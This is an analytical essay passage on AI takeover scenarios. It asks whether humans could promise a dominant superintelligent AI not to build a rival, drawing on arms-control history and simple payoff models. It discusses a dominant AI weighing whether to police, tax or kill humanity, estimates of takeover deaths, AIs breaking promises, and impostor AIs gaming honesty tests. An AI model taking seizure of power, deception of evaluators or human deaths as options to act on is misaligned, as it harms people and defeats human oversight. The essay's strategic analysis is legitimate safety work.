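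The dominant AI would have its own reason to begin with a pause. If a pause reliably stopped a real rival, the AI could protect itself without the losses of an attack, and it would not have to decide immediately whether the alarm was true. It would lose that reason if the flagged system could escape or copy itself before the pause took effect. Humans would also be weaker in the commission than either superpower was in Geneva. The United States and the Soviet Union could each walk out and resume building missiles, but humans who walked out might be attacked before they could build anything.

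## How a vague line gets crossed on purpose

A commission can clear up honest mistakes because both sides want the truth about them. It helps much less against people who are looking for a way around the promise. If the wording is vague, they can build something forbidden and claim they haven't.

### Why anyone would break the promise

Humans who could no longer harm the dominant AI would depend on its goodwill. A government that disliked how the AI treated it might start work on a rival to regain leverage and renegotiate, even if it never meant to use the rival. A firm might build a forbidden model for the money, because it would keep all the profit while everyone on Earth would share the risk that the AI retaliated.

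Pettier motives may also matter. Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), which announces the political scientist's book on territorial conquest, reports that states often seize land partly for reasons of image, domestic politics and military officers' ambitions. A laboratory director could likewise endanger humanity just to be first.

Even people who value the promise could break it out of fear that others will. Goldstein describes two sides deciding whether to limit a war, and his payoffs also fit two laboratories deciding whether to keep the promise. If both keep it, each gets 0.4, and if both break it, each gets 0.1. If only one breaks it, that laboratory gets 0.3 and the other gets 0. If *q* is the chance that the other laboratory keeps the promise, the expected payoff is 0.4*q* for keeping it and 0.3*q* + 0.1(1−*q*) for breaking it. Keeping the promise is better only if *q* is above one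 half.

Two laboratories that know each other might manage that much trust. But suppose there are 100 others, all acting independently, and a breach by any of them does the same damage. Each must then be about 99.3 per cent likely to hold back for there to be a roughly even chance that they all do, since 0.993¹⁰⁰ is about 0.5. A vague line makes such confidence harder to reach, because a laboratory can't tell whether a competitor working near the line has already crossed it.

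### Taking thin slices

People who want to cross the line can do it in small steps. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling describes a child whose parents have told him not to go in the water. He sits on the bank and puts his feet in. When nobody objects, he stands up, then starts to wade, and before long his parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight. Schelling calls these *salami tactics*, in which each step is too small to be worth a fight.

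A laboratory with a model at the limit could work toward a rival AI in small steps. It might retrain the model every month to keep its knowledge up to date, then let ten copies share notes, then rent the copies to an institute that studies cheaper ways to train hospital software. It could defend each step to an inspector, and after two years it might have built most of a rival.

Whether this would work depends on how the dominant AI assesses the slices. In the earlier example, the AI would tolerate up to a 1 per cent chance of losing its position. Suppose each slice adds a tenth of a percentage point. An AI that assessed every slice separately would never respond, while one that kept a running total would respond to the eleventh. An AI that expected more slices might respond even to the first, because letting it pass would encourage humans to try another, and humans would then have risked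 a war over a step that was trivial on its own.

States more often take territory in a single quick grab than bit by bit. Since 1918, only a few have repeatedly taken land from the same neighbour, among them Germany in the 1930s and several claimants to the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea.

### How states exploit red lines

A *red line* is a limit that one side sets and threatens to punish others for crossing. In *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis*, Altman (2015) argues that states in a crisis look for weaknesses in each other's red lines and take as much as they can without openly attacking. A line may be imprecise, incomplete or hard to verify. It may also be arbitrary, meaning that nothing distinguishes it from other places it could have been drawn.

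One of his two main cases is the Berlin blockade. In June 1948 the Soviet Union cut the roads, railways and canals into West Berlin. It did not attack the Western garrisons, but they would have had to use force to reopen the routes. The Western powers flew in supplies instead, and the Soviet Union would have had to shoot down their aircraft to stop them. In the other case, the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy had warned the Soviet Union not to put offensive missiles in Cuba. The Soviet Union shipped them in secret and described its weapons there as defensive, exploiting both the imprecision of the word "offensive" and the difficulty of checking.

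In the 1960s Israel promised not to be the first country to "introduce" nuclear weapons to the Middle East. In 1968 its ambassador in Washington, Yitzhak Rabin, suggested to American officials that a weapon did not count as introduced if nobody had tested or announced it. Canada supplied India with a reactor for peaceful purposes, and in 1974 India used plutonium from it to explode a nuclear device, which it called a peaceful explosion. A laboratory that had promised not to "deploy" a rival AI could likewise train one and leave it switched off.

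Altman (2018), in *Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence*, compares three ways to get a wallet. A robber can shoot the owner and take it, or threaten to shoot unless the owner hands it over. He can also use a *fait accompli*, which means grabbing the wallet and betting that the owner won't attack him to get it back. Altman (2017), in *By fait accompli, not coercion*, found that states seized territory by fait accompli 112 times between 1918 and 2016, whereas public threats persuaded states to give up territory only 13 times.

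Two-thirds of the land grabs in Altman's data targeted a grey area, either an ambiguous border or an island between two countries. Altman counts 36 seizures of islands since 1918, and only the one in the Falklands led to war. These figures don't prove that vagueness invites seizures, since states presumably grabbed what they already expected to keep. States sometimes misjudged this, and according to the Dickey Center, miscalculated faits accomplis set off many of the wars since 1945.

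A fait accompli can succeed only if the gain is limited. The AI would be unlikely to tolerate a finished rival, which could end its dominance. People are more likely to try a smaller breach that they hope the AI will accept, such as a model slightly over the limit that a million customers already use.

Altman thinks clear warnings don't reliably prevent such grabs. He often prefers a *tripwire*, such as a small garrison that could not stop an attack but that an attacker would have to fight. The dominant AI could get a similar effect by putting sealed meters on computer clusters. Tearing out a meter would be a clear violation, whereas a laboratory could argue for months about whether a training run was legal. But deploying a tripwire can provoke the other side, and humans might mistake the meters for preparations to attack.

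Great strength does not stop others from testing a line either. RAND, an American research institute, describes how Russia, China and Iran have stretched American thresholds with measures short of war, which can range from negotiation to assassination. An adversary can also ignore a line. Altman and Powers warned of this in *When Redlines Fail* (2022), three weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine, although they did not want the United States to give up red lines altogether.

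Lebovic (2016), in *Red Lines and Green Lights*, thinks that American debates about Soviet weapons focused on loopholes and neglected Soviet goals, which determined how much the loopholes mattered. Human goals likewise determine how much a loophole in the promise matters. A loophole that nobody wants to use does the dominant AI no harm, so it might gain more by treating humans well than by adding another clause.

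### Warships built to the limit

In 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed in Washington to limit their navies. They capped the total tonnage of each navy's battleships and limited each new battleship to 35,000 tons. They limited smaller warships to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, but let each navy build as many as it liked.

Cruisers of about 10,000 tons with 8-inch guns, the maximum allowed, soon became standard in all five navies, although most cruisers built during the First World War had been much smaller. Competition moved from battleships to cruisers.

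Designers also worked around the definitions. The treaty counted a ship as an aircraft carrier only if it weighed more than 10,000 tons, so Japan planned a carrier of about 8,000 tons, the *Ryūjō*, that would not count against its allowance. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 closed this gap by counting carriers of every size. It also capped the tonnage of cruisers with guns larger than 6.1 inches. Japan responded with the *Mogami* class, which carried 6.1-inch guns in turrets that a dockyard could replace with 8-inch ones. Japan replaced them in 1939 and 1940, after the treaties had lapsed.

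There was plain cheating too. In 1936 the Italian cruiser *Gorizia* had to stop at Gibraltar for repairs, where the British discovered that it was well over 10,000 tons.

The governments dealt with loopholes by writing further limits, which worked while all of them still wanted a treaty. But Japan wanted parity with the American and British navies. In December 1934 it gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty, which expired two years later. In 1937 it began building the *Yamato*, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons.

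The dominant AI would have to assume that every laboratory would build up to a precise limit, as the navies did, so the limit would have to be safe even if they all reached it at once. Another danger is a system that, like the *Mogami* class, complies with the limit but is designed for quick conversion. A laboratory could stop training a model just under the limit and keep the data, software and machines ready to continue.

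### A radar in the wrong place

The 1972 treaty on missile defence restricted large radars because they take years to build, and a country that already had a network of them could add interceptor missiles fairly quickly. It allowed the United States and the Soviet Union to put new early-warning radars only on the edge of their own territory, facing outward. The treaty exempted radars for tracking satellites.

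In 1983 American satellites spotted a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. It stood hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and faced north-east across thousands of kilometres of Soviet land. The Soviet Union said it was for tracking satellites. The Reagan administration answered that the radar's design and position suited missile warning, and declared it a violation of the treaty. Soviet officials in turn accused the United States of breaking the treaty by modernising radars in Greenland and Britain.

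The Soviet government let members of Congress visit the unfinished site in 1987 and halted construction soon afterwards. In September 1989 it agreed unconditionally to dismantle the radar. A month later its foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted to the Soviet parliament that the radar had broken the treaty. Soviet documents that became available later indicate that officials knew the site would break the treaty and chose it largely because building on the frozen ground farther north would have cost more.

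The rule about location was clear, and anyone with a map could see that the radar broke it. The argument still lasted six years because the exemption depended on purpose, and a radar that tracks satellites looks much like one that tracks missiles. A similarly vague exemption for "medical" AI could blur a clear limit on computation.

American officials were right about the breach, but those who saw it as preparation for a nationwide missile defence were probably wrong. If a dominant AI caught humans in a deliberate violation, it might likewise mistake an attempt to save money for a plot to overthrow it. The superpowers could wait six years because a half-built radar does nothing. The AI might have less time to find out the real motive, because people can use a half-trained model.

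### Boundaries that both sides recognise

These histories are a reason to choose lines that leave little to interpret, but precision may not be enough. Limits of 10²⁴ and 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP are equally precise. If humans ask to raise the limit from 10²⁴ to 1.1 × 10²⁴, nothing about the original limit gives the dominant AI a reason to refuse, and the same is true when they ask for 1.2 × 10²⁴.

Schelling thought that the limits most likely to hold are *focal points*, which each side expects the other to recognise without argument. If several people try to pick the same positive number without conferring, most will choose 1. In war, he wrote, such limits serve as "conventional stopping places or dividing lines". A river or a coastline can be one, and so can the complete absence of some weapon. A rule of "no gas" is easy to grasp, whereas if some gas were allowed, the two sides would have to settle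 how much, where and against whom.

Goldstein argues that humans and AIs may lack focal points for limiting a war. Many of the focal points in human wars rest on symmetry, since each side has cities and civilians that the other could harm in return, but an AI may have neither. His argument concerns wars that have already begun, and he sets aside AIs far stronger than humans, but the promise lacks symmetry too. If humans build a forbidden system, the dominant AI can't respond in kind, because the limit never applied to it.

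Goldstein mentions a proposal from the physicist Leo Szilard that might help, which is to publish a "price list" that matches each possible attack to a specific loss. The dominant AI could announce, for example, that it would shut down two legal clusters for every illegal one it found. Both sides would then know the consequence of a small breach, and the AI would have a response short of war.

He may also understate how much the two sides would have in common. An AI trained on human writing would know that people choose 1, and could probably predict which boundaries they would find natural. Humans would have more trouble predicting which boundaries the AI found natural. They would also have to worry that it understood their boundaries perfectly but felt no obligation to respect them.

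Several lines might be obvious enough to both sides. The most obvious is *no AI at all*, but it is less simple than "no gas" because people have never agreed on what counts as AI. Spam filters, chess programs and airline pricing software could all arguably qualify. The parties would have to agree on a definition, and designers would work around it as they worked around the definition of an aircraft carrier. A definition broad enough to prevent this would come close to banning computers.

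*No AI that writes AI* is more permissive, and it addresses the worry that permitted systems could speed up work on a rival. Goldstein similarly recommends limiting the ability of AI systems to improve AI. But programmers have already crossed this line gradually, letting software complete a word, then a line, then a whole program. To stop entirely, they would have to give up tools they use every day, and an inspector can't tell from a finished program whether a person typed it. The line would also miss a rival that people wrote entirely by hand.

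The rule *nothing above human level* would be easy to remember, but it has no single meaning. A pocket calculator is far above human level at arithmetic. Someone would have to choose the tasks and decide whether "human" meant an average adult or the best expert. The boundary may also matter only to humans. A thousand cooperating copies of a system just below human level might threaten one dominant AI, while a single system far above that level might be no danger to another.

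The sharpest candidate is *nothing beyond a fixed list* of existing models. An inspector could calculate a short fingerprint from each model's file and compare it with the registered one, since changing a single number in the model would change the fingerprint. Today's models are also a natural place to stop because the parties need no theory to justify stopping there. But humans could never improve a model on the list, even to correct a dangerous fault, unless the parties agreed to an exception. Each request to add a slightly better model would then be another attempt to move the line a little. The list would also leave open how many copies people could run and what software they could connect to them.

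### What a sharp line gives up

People who can't tell where a line runs may keep well away from it. A calculation with invented numbers shows when this helps. Suppose the strongest system a laboratory can build has a capability of 100, and the laboratory gains one unit for each point of capability in the system it builds. If it crosses the line, it loses *L* units.

With a sharp line at 80, the laboratory gets 80 by stopping there and 100 − *L* by building the strongest system, so it stops if *L* is more than 20. If the line is instead equally likely to be anywhere between 60 and 100, each point beyond 60 gains the laboratory one unit but adds a 1 in 40 chance of losing *L*. So the laboratory stops at 60 if *L* is more than 40 and goes to 100 if *L* is less than 40.

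Vagueness therefore makes careful laboratories more careful, since they stop at 60 instead of 80. But it makes some others more reckless, since a laboratory with 30 to lose would respect the sharp line and ignore the vague one. The dominant AI has more to fear from one reckless laboratory than it gains from the extra caution of a hundred careful ones, so the vague line is probably worse for it. That would change if every laboratory believed that crossing the line would bring disaster on itself, but a laboratory that expected somebody else to cross it anyway would not believe this.

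The legal scholar Louis Kaplow compares two kinds of law in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992). A rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, settles in advance what people may do, while a standard, such as a ban on driving at "excessive speed", leaves a judge to decide afterwards. A good rule takes more work to write, but is easier to follow and apply. Kaplow concludes that rules suit situations that come up often, and standards suit those that are rare and varied.

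Suppose experts need 1,000 days to write a rule and one day to apply it to each AI project, while a standard takes one day to write and five days to apply to each project. The rule saves work after about 250 projects. With 10,000 projects a year, humans would reach that number in nine days. Even if new technology made the rule obsolete every four months, it would still take much less work than the standard.

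His reasoning therefore favours a rule for ordinary projects and leaves some room for a standard in strange cases that nobody foresaw. But a standard needs a judge whose decisions people can roughly predict, and the promise may not have one. His comparison also concerns the total cost to society, whereas the dominant AI might care very little about the burden on humans of working out what the promise meant.

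Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström study a different kind of vagueness in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (2008). In their model, a small power can refuse inspections, leaving a big power unsure whether the small power has dangerous weapons. This doubt is a partial substitute for the weapons, so the small power has less reason to acquire them. The big power may gain from this, although the uncertainty also harms it.

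The inequality between the two sides fits the promise well, and humans would also know things about their own projects that the dominant AI did not. But doubt can replace weapons only if the stronger side would hesitate to attack an opponent that might be armed. The dominant AI might hesitate if it thought humans had a working rival, but if it thought they had a half-built one, doubt would give it a reason to strike before they finished. Humans also might not be able to keep the AI's inspectors out.

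The parties could define the line precisely but leave the punishment vague. The North Atlantic Treaty of 1949 does roughly this. The trigger is an armed attack on a member, but each of the others commits only to "such action as it deems necessary", so an attacker can't predict exactly how they will respond to a small violation. A vague punishment would help a dominant AI deter deliberate breaches, but Szilard's price list would do more to reassure humans that a small mistake would not bring a large punishment.

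### The dominant AI as judge

Whoever interprets a vague line has some power to move it. In 1985 the Reagan administration announced a new reading of the treaty on missile defence, one that permitted tests in space that earlier American governments had considered illegal. Congress disagreed and restricted funding for such tests, and in 1993 a new administration returned to the older reading. A dominant AI interpreting the human promise would face neither check, because nobody would control its budget and no election could replace it.

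States can take disputes to international courts, but these courts have little power over the strongest states. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had broken international law by supporting rebels in Nicaragua and mining its harbours. The United States had already withdrawn from the case, and it vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply. Nicaragua at least had a judgment it could show to other governments. Humans could set up a court to hear disputes about the promise, but the dominant AI could, by definition, overrule any human institution.

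The AI would still have a selfish reason to judge fairly. Schelling points out that threatening to shoot people if they take another step works only if they believe they won't be shot for standing still. Suppose humans gain 10 by breaking the promise and lose 100 if the AI decides that they have broken it. If it condemns 95 per cent of real breaches and 5 per cent of innocent projects, breaking the promise raises humans' average loss from 5 to 95. That increase is far greater than the 10 they gain, so they do better to keep the promise. But if the AI interprets the line so freely that it also condemns 90 per cent of innocent projects, a breach raises their average loss by only 5, so they do better to cheat.

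That reason holds only while the AI wants the promise to work. Once it would gain more by removing humans, it could declare that they had crossed a vague line, and humans could not prove otherwise. It might not need an excuse, but one could be useful if the dominant AI were a coalition. Some members might have agreed to leave humans alone as long as humans kept their word. A member that wanted the energy in the biosphere could then argue that a hospital's new AI model was a rival, and looser wording would make the others easier to persuade.

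## How much human AI development a dominant AI could tolerate

A dominant AI that interprets the promise can decide how much AI to allow humans. It could forbid AI entirely, or let people use almost any AI as long as the dominant AI ran the systems itself. No published work seems to rank the arrangements between these extremes, so the ratings here are inferences from the four demands on a line.

### Six settlements

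| Settlement | Coverage | Permissiveness | Decidability | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No human AI | High, if the AI can search ordinary computers | Very low | Fair, since people disagree about what counts as AI | High |
| A frozen list of existing systems | High, if the list also limits copies | Low | High | Fair |
| A fixed ceiling | Fair | Moderate | High for computation, low for capability | Low |
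| A ceiling that rises with the dominant AI's strength | Fair | High, if the AI keeps growing | Low | High in principle |
| Development under the AI's supervision | High | Whatever the AI allows | High after a ruling, low before it | High |
| Services that the AI supplies | High | High for users, none for builders | Fair | High |

The settlements are ordered from strictest to loosest by how much AI people could use, but the last limits how much they could build as strictly as the first does.

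Under a total ban, humans would lose all the AI they already use, including any that could help them check what the dominant AI told them.

A frozen list would let humans keep today's AI systems but not improve them. A medical model from 2026 would have no information about a disease that appeared in 2030 unless its users described the disease in each query. The list would also need a limit on chips, because if the price of computing halved every two years, the same budget would pay for 32 times as many copies after ten years.

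With a fixed ceiling, humans could invent new kinds of AI until they reached it. They would lose little at first and more each year, as the gap grew between what they had and what they could have built. If the ceiling were a limit on computation, it would also become less effective as better training methods let humans build more capable AI with the same amount of computation.

A ceiling that rises with the AI's strength avoids some of this. In the simple model used earlier, each side's chance of winning a war equals its share of the two sides' combined strength. If humans may build up to 1 per cent of the dominant AI's strength, their chance at that limit is 0.01/1.01, or just under 1 per cent, however strong the AI becomes. Of the settlements listed, this one does the most to stop human leverage from shrinking as the AI grows.

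If the ceiling depended on the dominant AI's current strength, the AI could understate that strength to keep the ceiling low, and any accident that weakened it would put legal systems over the limit. The parties could avoid both problems by using a delay instead, letting humans build anything that matched the AI's published test results from three years before. That ceiling would never fall. If the AI doubled in capability every four months, humans would stay nine doublings behind, at about 0.2 per cent of its current level. If it stopped improving, they could legally catch up within three years.

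Supervision would mean asking the AI to approve each project. A laboratory would get a definite answer, but it could not predict that answer and would have to reveal everything it planned. The AI might also refuse projects for reasons unrelated to rivals. Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, points out that human rulers have sometimes limited their own powers so that their subjects would invest more. He suggests that a superintelligence might do the same by committing to a fixed tax schedule or to due process before any seizure. A supervising AI could similarly agree to answer within 30 days and never withdraw an approval, but it would gain from this only if it wanted what the laboratories produced.

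If the dominant AI supplied the services itself, people might get better medicine than any AI of their own could provide. But they would depend on it completely, and after a few decades hardly anyone would know how to build a replacement. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* describes a similar future, in which humans could live very well on the resources the AIs left them but would never have enough for any human to grow as capable as the AIs in charge.

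### How much it takes to police people

The dominant AI's choice among these settlements depends partly on how much effort it takes to monitor people. Soares thinks monitoring takes too much effort. In a footnote to *But why would the AI kill us?*, he compares it with killing humans and asks, "Why leave clever antagonists at your rear?"

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano disagreed in a comment under the post. He guessed that killing humans would increase an AI's resources by between a billionth and a trillionth. He wrote that even a moderately advanced civilisation could keep the chance of serious inconvenience from humans below one in a billion using much less than a trillionth of its resources. A trillionth of what humanity has today is about $100 a year. On his figures, the AI has so little to gain or lose either way that even a faint preference about whether humans survive would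 determine whether it killed them.

Another commenter argued that several superintelligent police for every person would use little energy compared with people's own bodies, and would be extra copies of defences the AI had already built everywhere else. *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (2026) likewise expects a sufficiently advanced AI to find keeping humans well a negligible burden.

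Soares replied that he had only meant to collect the basic arguments about an AI completely indifferent to people, and that he had not thought much about the finer question. He did not dispute the figures in detail.

Both sides could be right about different times. Three AI guards for each of 8 billion people would use 24 trillion watts if each guard used a kilowatt, roughly what one advanced chip needs with its cooling. That is slightly more than all the energy humans use today, so an AI that still relied on human power stations could not run them. The sun gives off 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, so an AI that had captured all of the sun's output would need only one part in 16 trillion of it to run the guards.

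Where the line is drawn can change this figure. If the promise covered only work that needed large numbers of advanced chips, the AI might have to guard only the people who could get them. If that were one person in a thousand, the guards would use 24 billion watts, about the output of two dozen large nuclear reactors. If the promise also covered work on home computers, the AI would have to guard nearly everyone.

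Christiano thought weak AIs in conflict were more dangerous than a secure superintelligence. A weak AI might carry out threats to make people back down, or find that killing them was the only way to make itself safe from them. Powerful AIs fighting one another might also seize what humans need to live. A civilisation gains almost nothing by growing a few days faster, but doing so could give one side in a war a much larger share of everything. Soares expected less of this fighting because he thought a single AI could gain a decisive lead quickly enough to keep it short.

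If Christiano is right, the AI most threatened by a human-built rival is also the least able to police people. A promise not to build one would then be most valuable to an AI that had only just become dominant.

### Deaths the promise could prevent

In notes that Redwood Research published in 2025, Ryan Greenblatt estimated how many people an AI takeover would kill. He considers AIs that have gone badly against their developers' intentions and seized effectively all power. He guesses that about half of all people would die on average, with a 25 per cent chance of human extinction. He calls the notes low-effort and the subject very speculative.

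Greenblatt expects industrial expansion to cause the most deaths. AIs building factories and power plants as fast as possible might boil the oceans or dismantle the biosphere, and he thinks this alone has a 15 per cent chance of causing extinction. Keeping people alive would probably delay the expansion by less than a month, and the AIs would lose well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. A slight motive to spare people could therefore be enough. He puts the chance that the AIs have at least a slight motive at about 85 per cent, and the chance that they have one and it is enough at about 70 per cent. It might not be enough if the AIs were impatient, were racing one another, or never got round to such a small priority.

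One reader accepted the structure of this argument but thought there was at most a 10 to 15 per cent chance that AIs would care even a little. On that estimate, expansion would probably kill almost everyone.

Greenblatt gives a 4 per cent chance that AIs would cause extinction because they actively wanted to kill people or alter them beyond recognition. The remaining deaths would come from AIs seizing and keeping power, although an AI that temporarily needed human allies might spare people. If industrial expansion has not already caused extinction, he expects the struggle for power to kill about 25 per cent of people on average, with a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone.

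A promise not to build a rival would mainly affect deaths from the struggle for power. Greenblatt's guesses imply an 85 per cent chance that expansion does not cause extinction. Multiplying this by the 25 per cent figure for deaths from the struggle gives about 21 per cent, so the promise could save at most about a fifth of humanity. The true figure would be lower because many of these people would die during the takeover, before anyone could make a promise to the winner.

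### Between redundant and untrusted

A human promise not to build a rival seems useless to the dominant AI. If the AI can catch every attempt, it gains nothing from the promise, and if it can't, it has little reason to trust humans, because they could break the promise without being caught.

There is a range between these cases. Let *b*₀ be the chance that humans ever try to build a rival if they have promised nothing, and *b*₁ the chance that they try despite a promise. Let *d* be the chance that the AI notices and stops an attempt in time, and let τ be the largest chance of losing its position that it will tolerate. For simplicity, assume that any rival it misses will displace it, and leave out the resources that policing takes. The AI tolerates humans who have promised nothing if *b*₀(1−*d*) ≤ τ, and humans who have promised if *b*₁(1−*d*) ≤ τ. The promise therefore changes its decision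 when

1 − τ/*b*₁ ≤ *d* < 1 − τ/*b*₀.

Suppose *b*₀ is 50 per cent, *b*₁ is 5 per cent and τ is 1 per cent, as in the earlier example. Without a promise, the AI must be able to stop 98 per cent of attempts before it will leave humans alone. With one, it needs to stop only 80 per cent. So the promise may save humanity if the AI can stop between 80 and 98 per cent of attempts.

The size of this range depends heavily on τ, the loss from removing humans' capacity to build AI as a share of the value of the AI's position. If τ were 0.01 per cent, the AI would have to stop 99.98 per cent of attempts without a promise and 99.8 per cent with one. Only a very narrow set of AIs would fall between those figures. Even a faint regard for humans could raise τ and widen the range, so that the promise would make a difference in more cases.

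The size of the range also depends on how much the promise changes what people do. A declaration that a few governments signed and every laboratory ignored would leave *b*₁ close to *b*₀, and the range would almost vanish. The AI must also know that the promise has had an effect. If it wrongly believed that *b*₁ was still 50 per cent, it would attack people who meant to keep their word.

Weak policing makes the promise less reliable, because people are more likely to break it when they expect to get away with it. If a group would gain *G* by building a rival and lose *L* by being caught, it does better to try whenever the chance of being caught, *d*, is below *G*/(*G*+*L*). That threshold is 80 per cent for a group with four times as much to gain as to lose, and 90 per cent for one with nine times as much to gain. If many groups were like the second, the promise would fail when *d* was just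 below 90 per cent, and would help only between 90 and 98 per cent.

Humans could move the AI into the range themselves by accepting more monitoring. If the AI could stop only 70 per cent of attempts to build a rival by spying on humans, it would attack whether they promised or not. If the promise also let it put meters on every large computer cluster, and this raised its success rate to 90 per cent, it would leave humans alone. The promise would still have some use above 98 per cent, because the AI could watch less closely and remain safe enough. That would spare humans some of the inspections that expose their weaknesses. But the AI would have little reason to watch less closely once watching everyone took only a trillionth of its resources.

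The range may therefore exist only for a limited time. A newly dominant AI might be too poor at policing to trust anyone, then become good enough for a promise to matter, and later become so good that it no longer needed one. In that case, humans would want to have a line ready before the AI became dominant, because negotiating one could take longer than the opportunity lasts.

### When a strict line defeats itself

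A stricter line keeps humans further from building a rival, but it also gives them more reason to break their promise, so the strictest line may not be the safest for a dominant AI. The table uses invented figures to show how these two effects could combine.

| What humans may build | Chance that somebody tries to build a rival | Chance that the AI misses the attempt | Chance of a rival |
|---|---|---|---|
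| Nothing | 60% | 2% | 1.2% |
| Up to 10% of a rival's level | 10% | 3% | 0.3% |
| Up to 60% of a rival's level | 5% | 10% | 0.5% |
| Up to 95% of a rival's level | 4% | 50% | 2% |

An AI that tolerated a 1 per cent chance would reject the loosest ceiling because people could get from a permitted system to a rival before the AI responded. It would also reject a total ban, because so many more people would then try to build a rival.

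People might break a total ban for several reasons. A parent whose child could have been saved by a forbidden medical model would have a much stronger motive than someone who only had to use a slightly slower chatbot. Skilled engineers would have no legal work in their field, and laboratories would have no lawful business to lose. The AI also couldn't punish a small breach by closing legal clusters, since there would be none, so it would have to either ignore the breach or do something much worse.

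These effects might fade. After 50 years of a ban, the chips would have worn out and most of the engineers would be dead, so anyone who still wanted a rival would find it much harder to build one. A total ban is therefore most likely to defeat itself in its early decades, when the AI is probably also at its weakest.

The dominant AI could reduce the temptation to break the promise by supplying the services humans had given up, without letting them build anything. If its medical advice were better than any forbidden model's, a family with a sick child would have no reason to go to a smuggler. But people who wanted independence from the AI would be as tempted as before, and they are the most likely to build a rival.

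### When only one side is bound

Some alignment researchers have considered asking an AI, rather than humans, to make a promise. They would look for an AI about as capable as a person that would keep its word even in extreme situations, and let it become strong enough to take over the world. In return, it would promise to stop every attempt to build AI with human-level general ability for 1,000 years, while otherwise affecting human life as little as possible. It and humanity would then share the universe's resources equally.

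Under this plan, the AI would have to work out where the line was and enforce it. An order to destroy all computers would leave little to interpret but would do enormous harm. Allowing any computing unrelated to general AI would do much less harm, but the AI would have to decide what was related. The wording would matter less than it does in the human promise, because precision is most valuable when each side expects the other to look for loopholes, and an honourable AI would try to do what both sides had meant.

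Finding an honourable AI could be extremely hard. Even if one in ten billion human-level minds would keep such a promise, a test that wrongly passed one in a billion of the others would pass about ten impostors for every honourable mind. The impostors would also have a strong incentive to study the test.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, another page of the online supplement to their book, that such a bargain would fail. They consider an AI that humans can still shut down and that promises them a share of the universe if they let it grow. They see human honour as an accident of evolution. Keeping promises helped our ancestors build reputations, and a general dislike of cheating evolved more easily than the ability to calculate when cheating would pay. Training is unlikely to produce the same shortcut in an AI. Even people often stop acting honourably when the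 other side becomes weak, as European colonists did when they broke treaties with Native American tribes that could no longer resist.

Yudkowsky and Soares also see no practical reason for a superintelligence to keep its word, since nobody could punish it for breaking it. Some AI might be able to bind itself to a promise, but humans could not distinguish it from an AI that was lying or was mistaken about what it would later become. Yudkowsky and Soares compare an AI's promise to one that an adult made at age four.

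They do think two superintelligences could trust each other. Their institute designed a program called FairBot, which cooperates with another program only if it can prove from the other's code that the other will cooperate too. Two FairBots cooperate even if their code is completely different. The method works because each side can examine how the other makes decisions, which humans can't do with an AI.

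Their comparison with a four-year-old applies less to an AI that is already dominant when it makes the bargain, although that AI could also keep changing. Their point about punishment applies fully. Humans might therefore have no way to know whether a dominant AI would keep its promise, even if it understood them well enough to know whether they would keep theirs.

A precise line would still help humans in that case. Even an AI that had promised nothing would leave them alone as long as the line kept the risk of a rival below what the AI would lose by attacking. If attacking became easy enough, the line would stop protecting humans, even if they had never crossed it. They would therefore have good reason to avoid concessions they could not take back.

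The AI might also hold back because it wanted what people produced. Thompson models a superintelligence that gives human welfare no weight and faces no rival. It can seize everything now, after which people produce very little, or it can take a smaller amount in every round. If seizing everything yields *S* now and *s* in each later round, and taxing yields *T* in every round, it prefers to tax when

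δ(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*,

where δ is how much it values the next round relative to the present one. If *S* is 100, *s* is 5 and *T* is 20, it taxes as long as δ is at least 0.84. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient enough, because it has no natural lifespan. He warns that training AIs to care only about the near future, which some researchers have proposed as a safety measure, could encourage them to seize everything at once.

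This protection ends once the AI could replace humans and get what they make with fewer resources. Soares thinks a capable enough AI would rearrange people's atoms into a better trading partner. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* also predicts that fully developed AIs will have no practical use for humans, but says a little goodwill would be enough to keep them alive.

Thompson's model also shows what humans might give up by making the promise. In the model, people do better when several equally strong superintelligences compete for what they produce, because people will leave an AI that takes too much. Under a single dominant AI, they have no other AI to move to. A rival might start a war that killed everyone, but if it only competed for human work, it could be the only thing that made the dominant AI treat people better.
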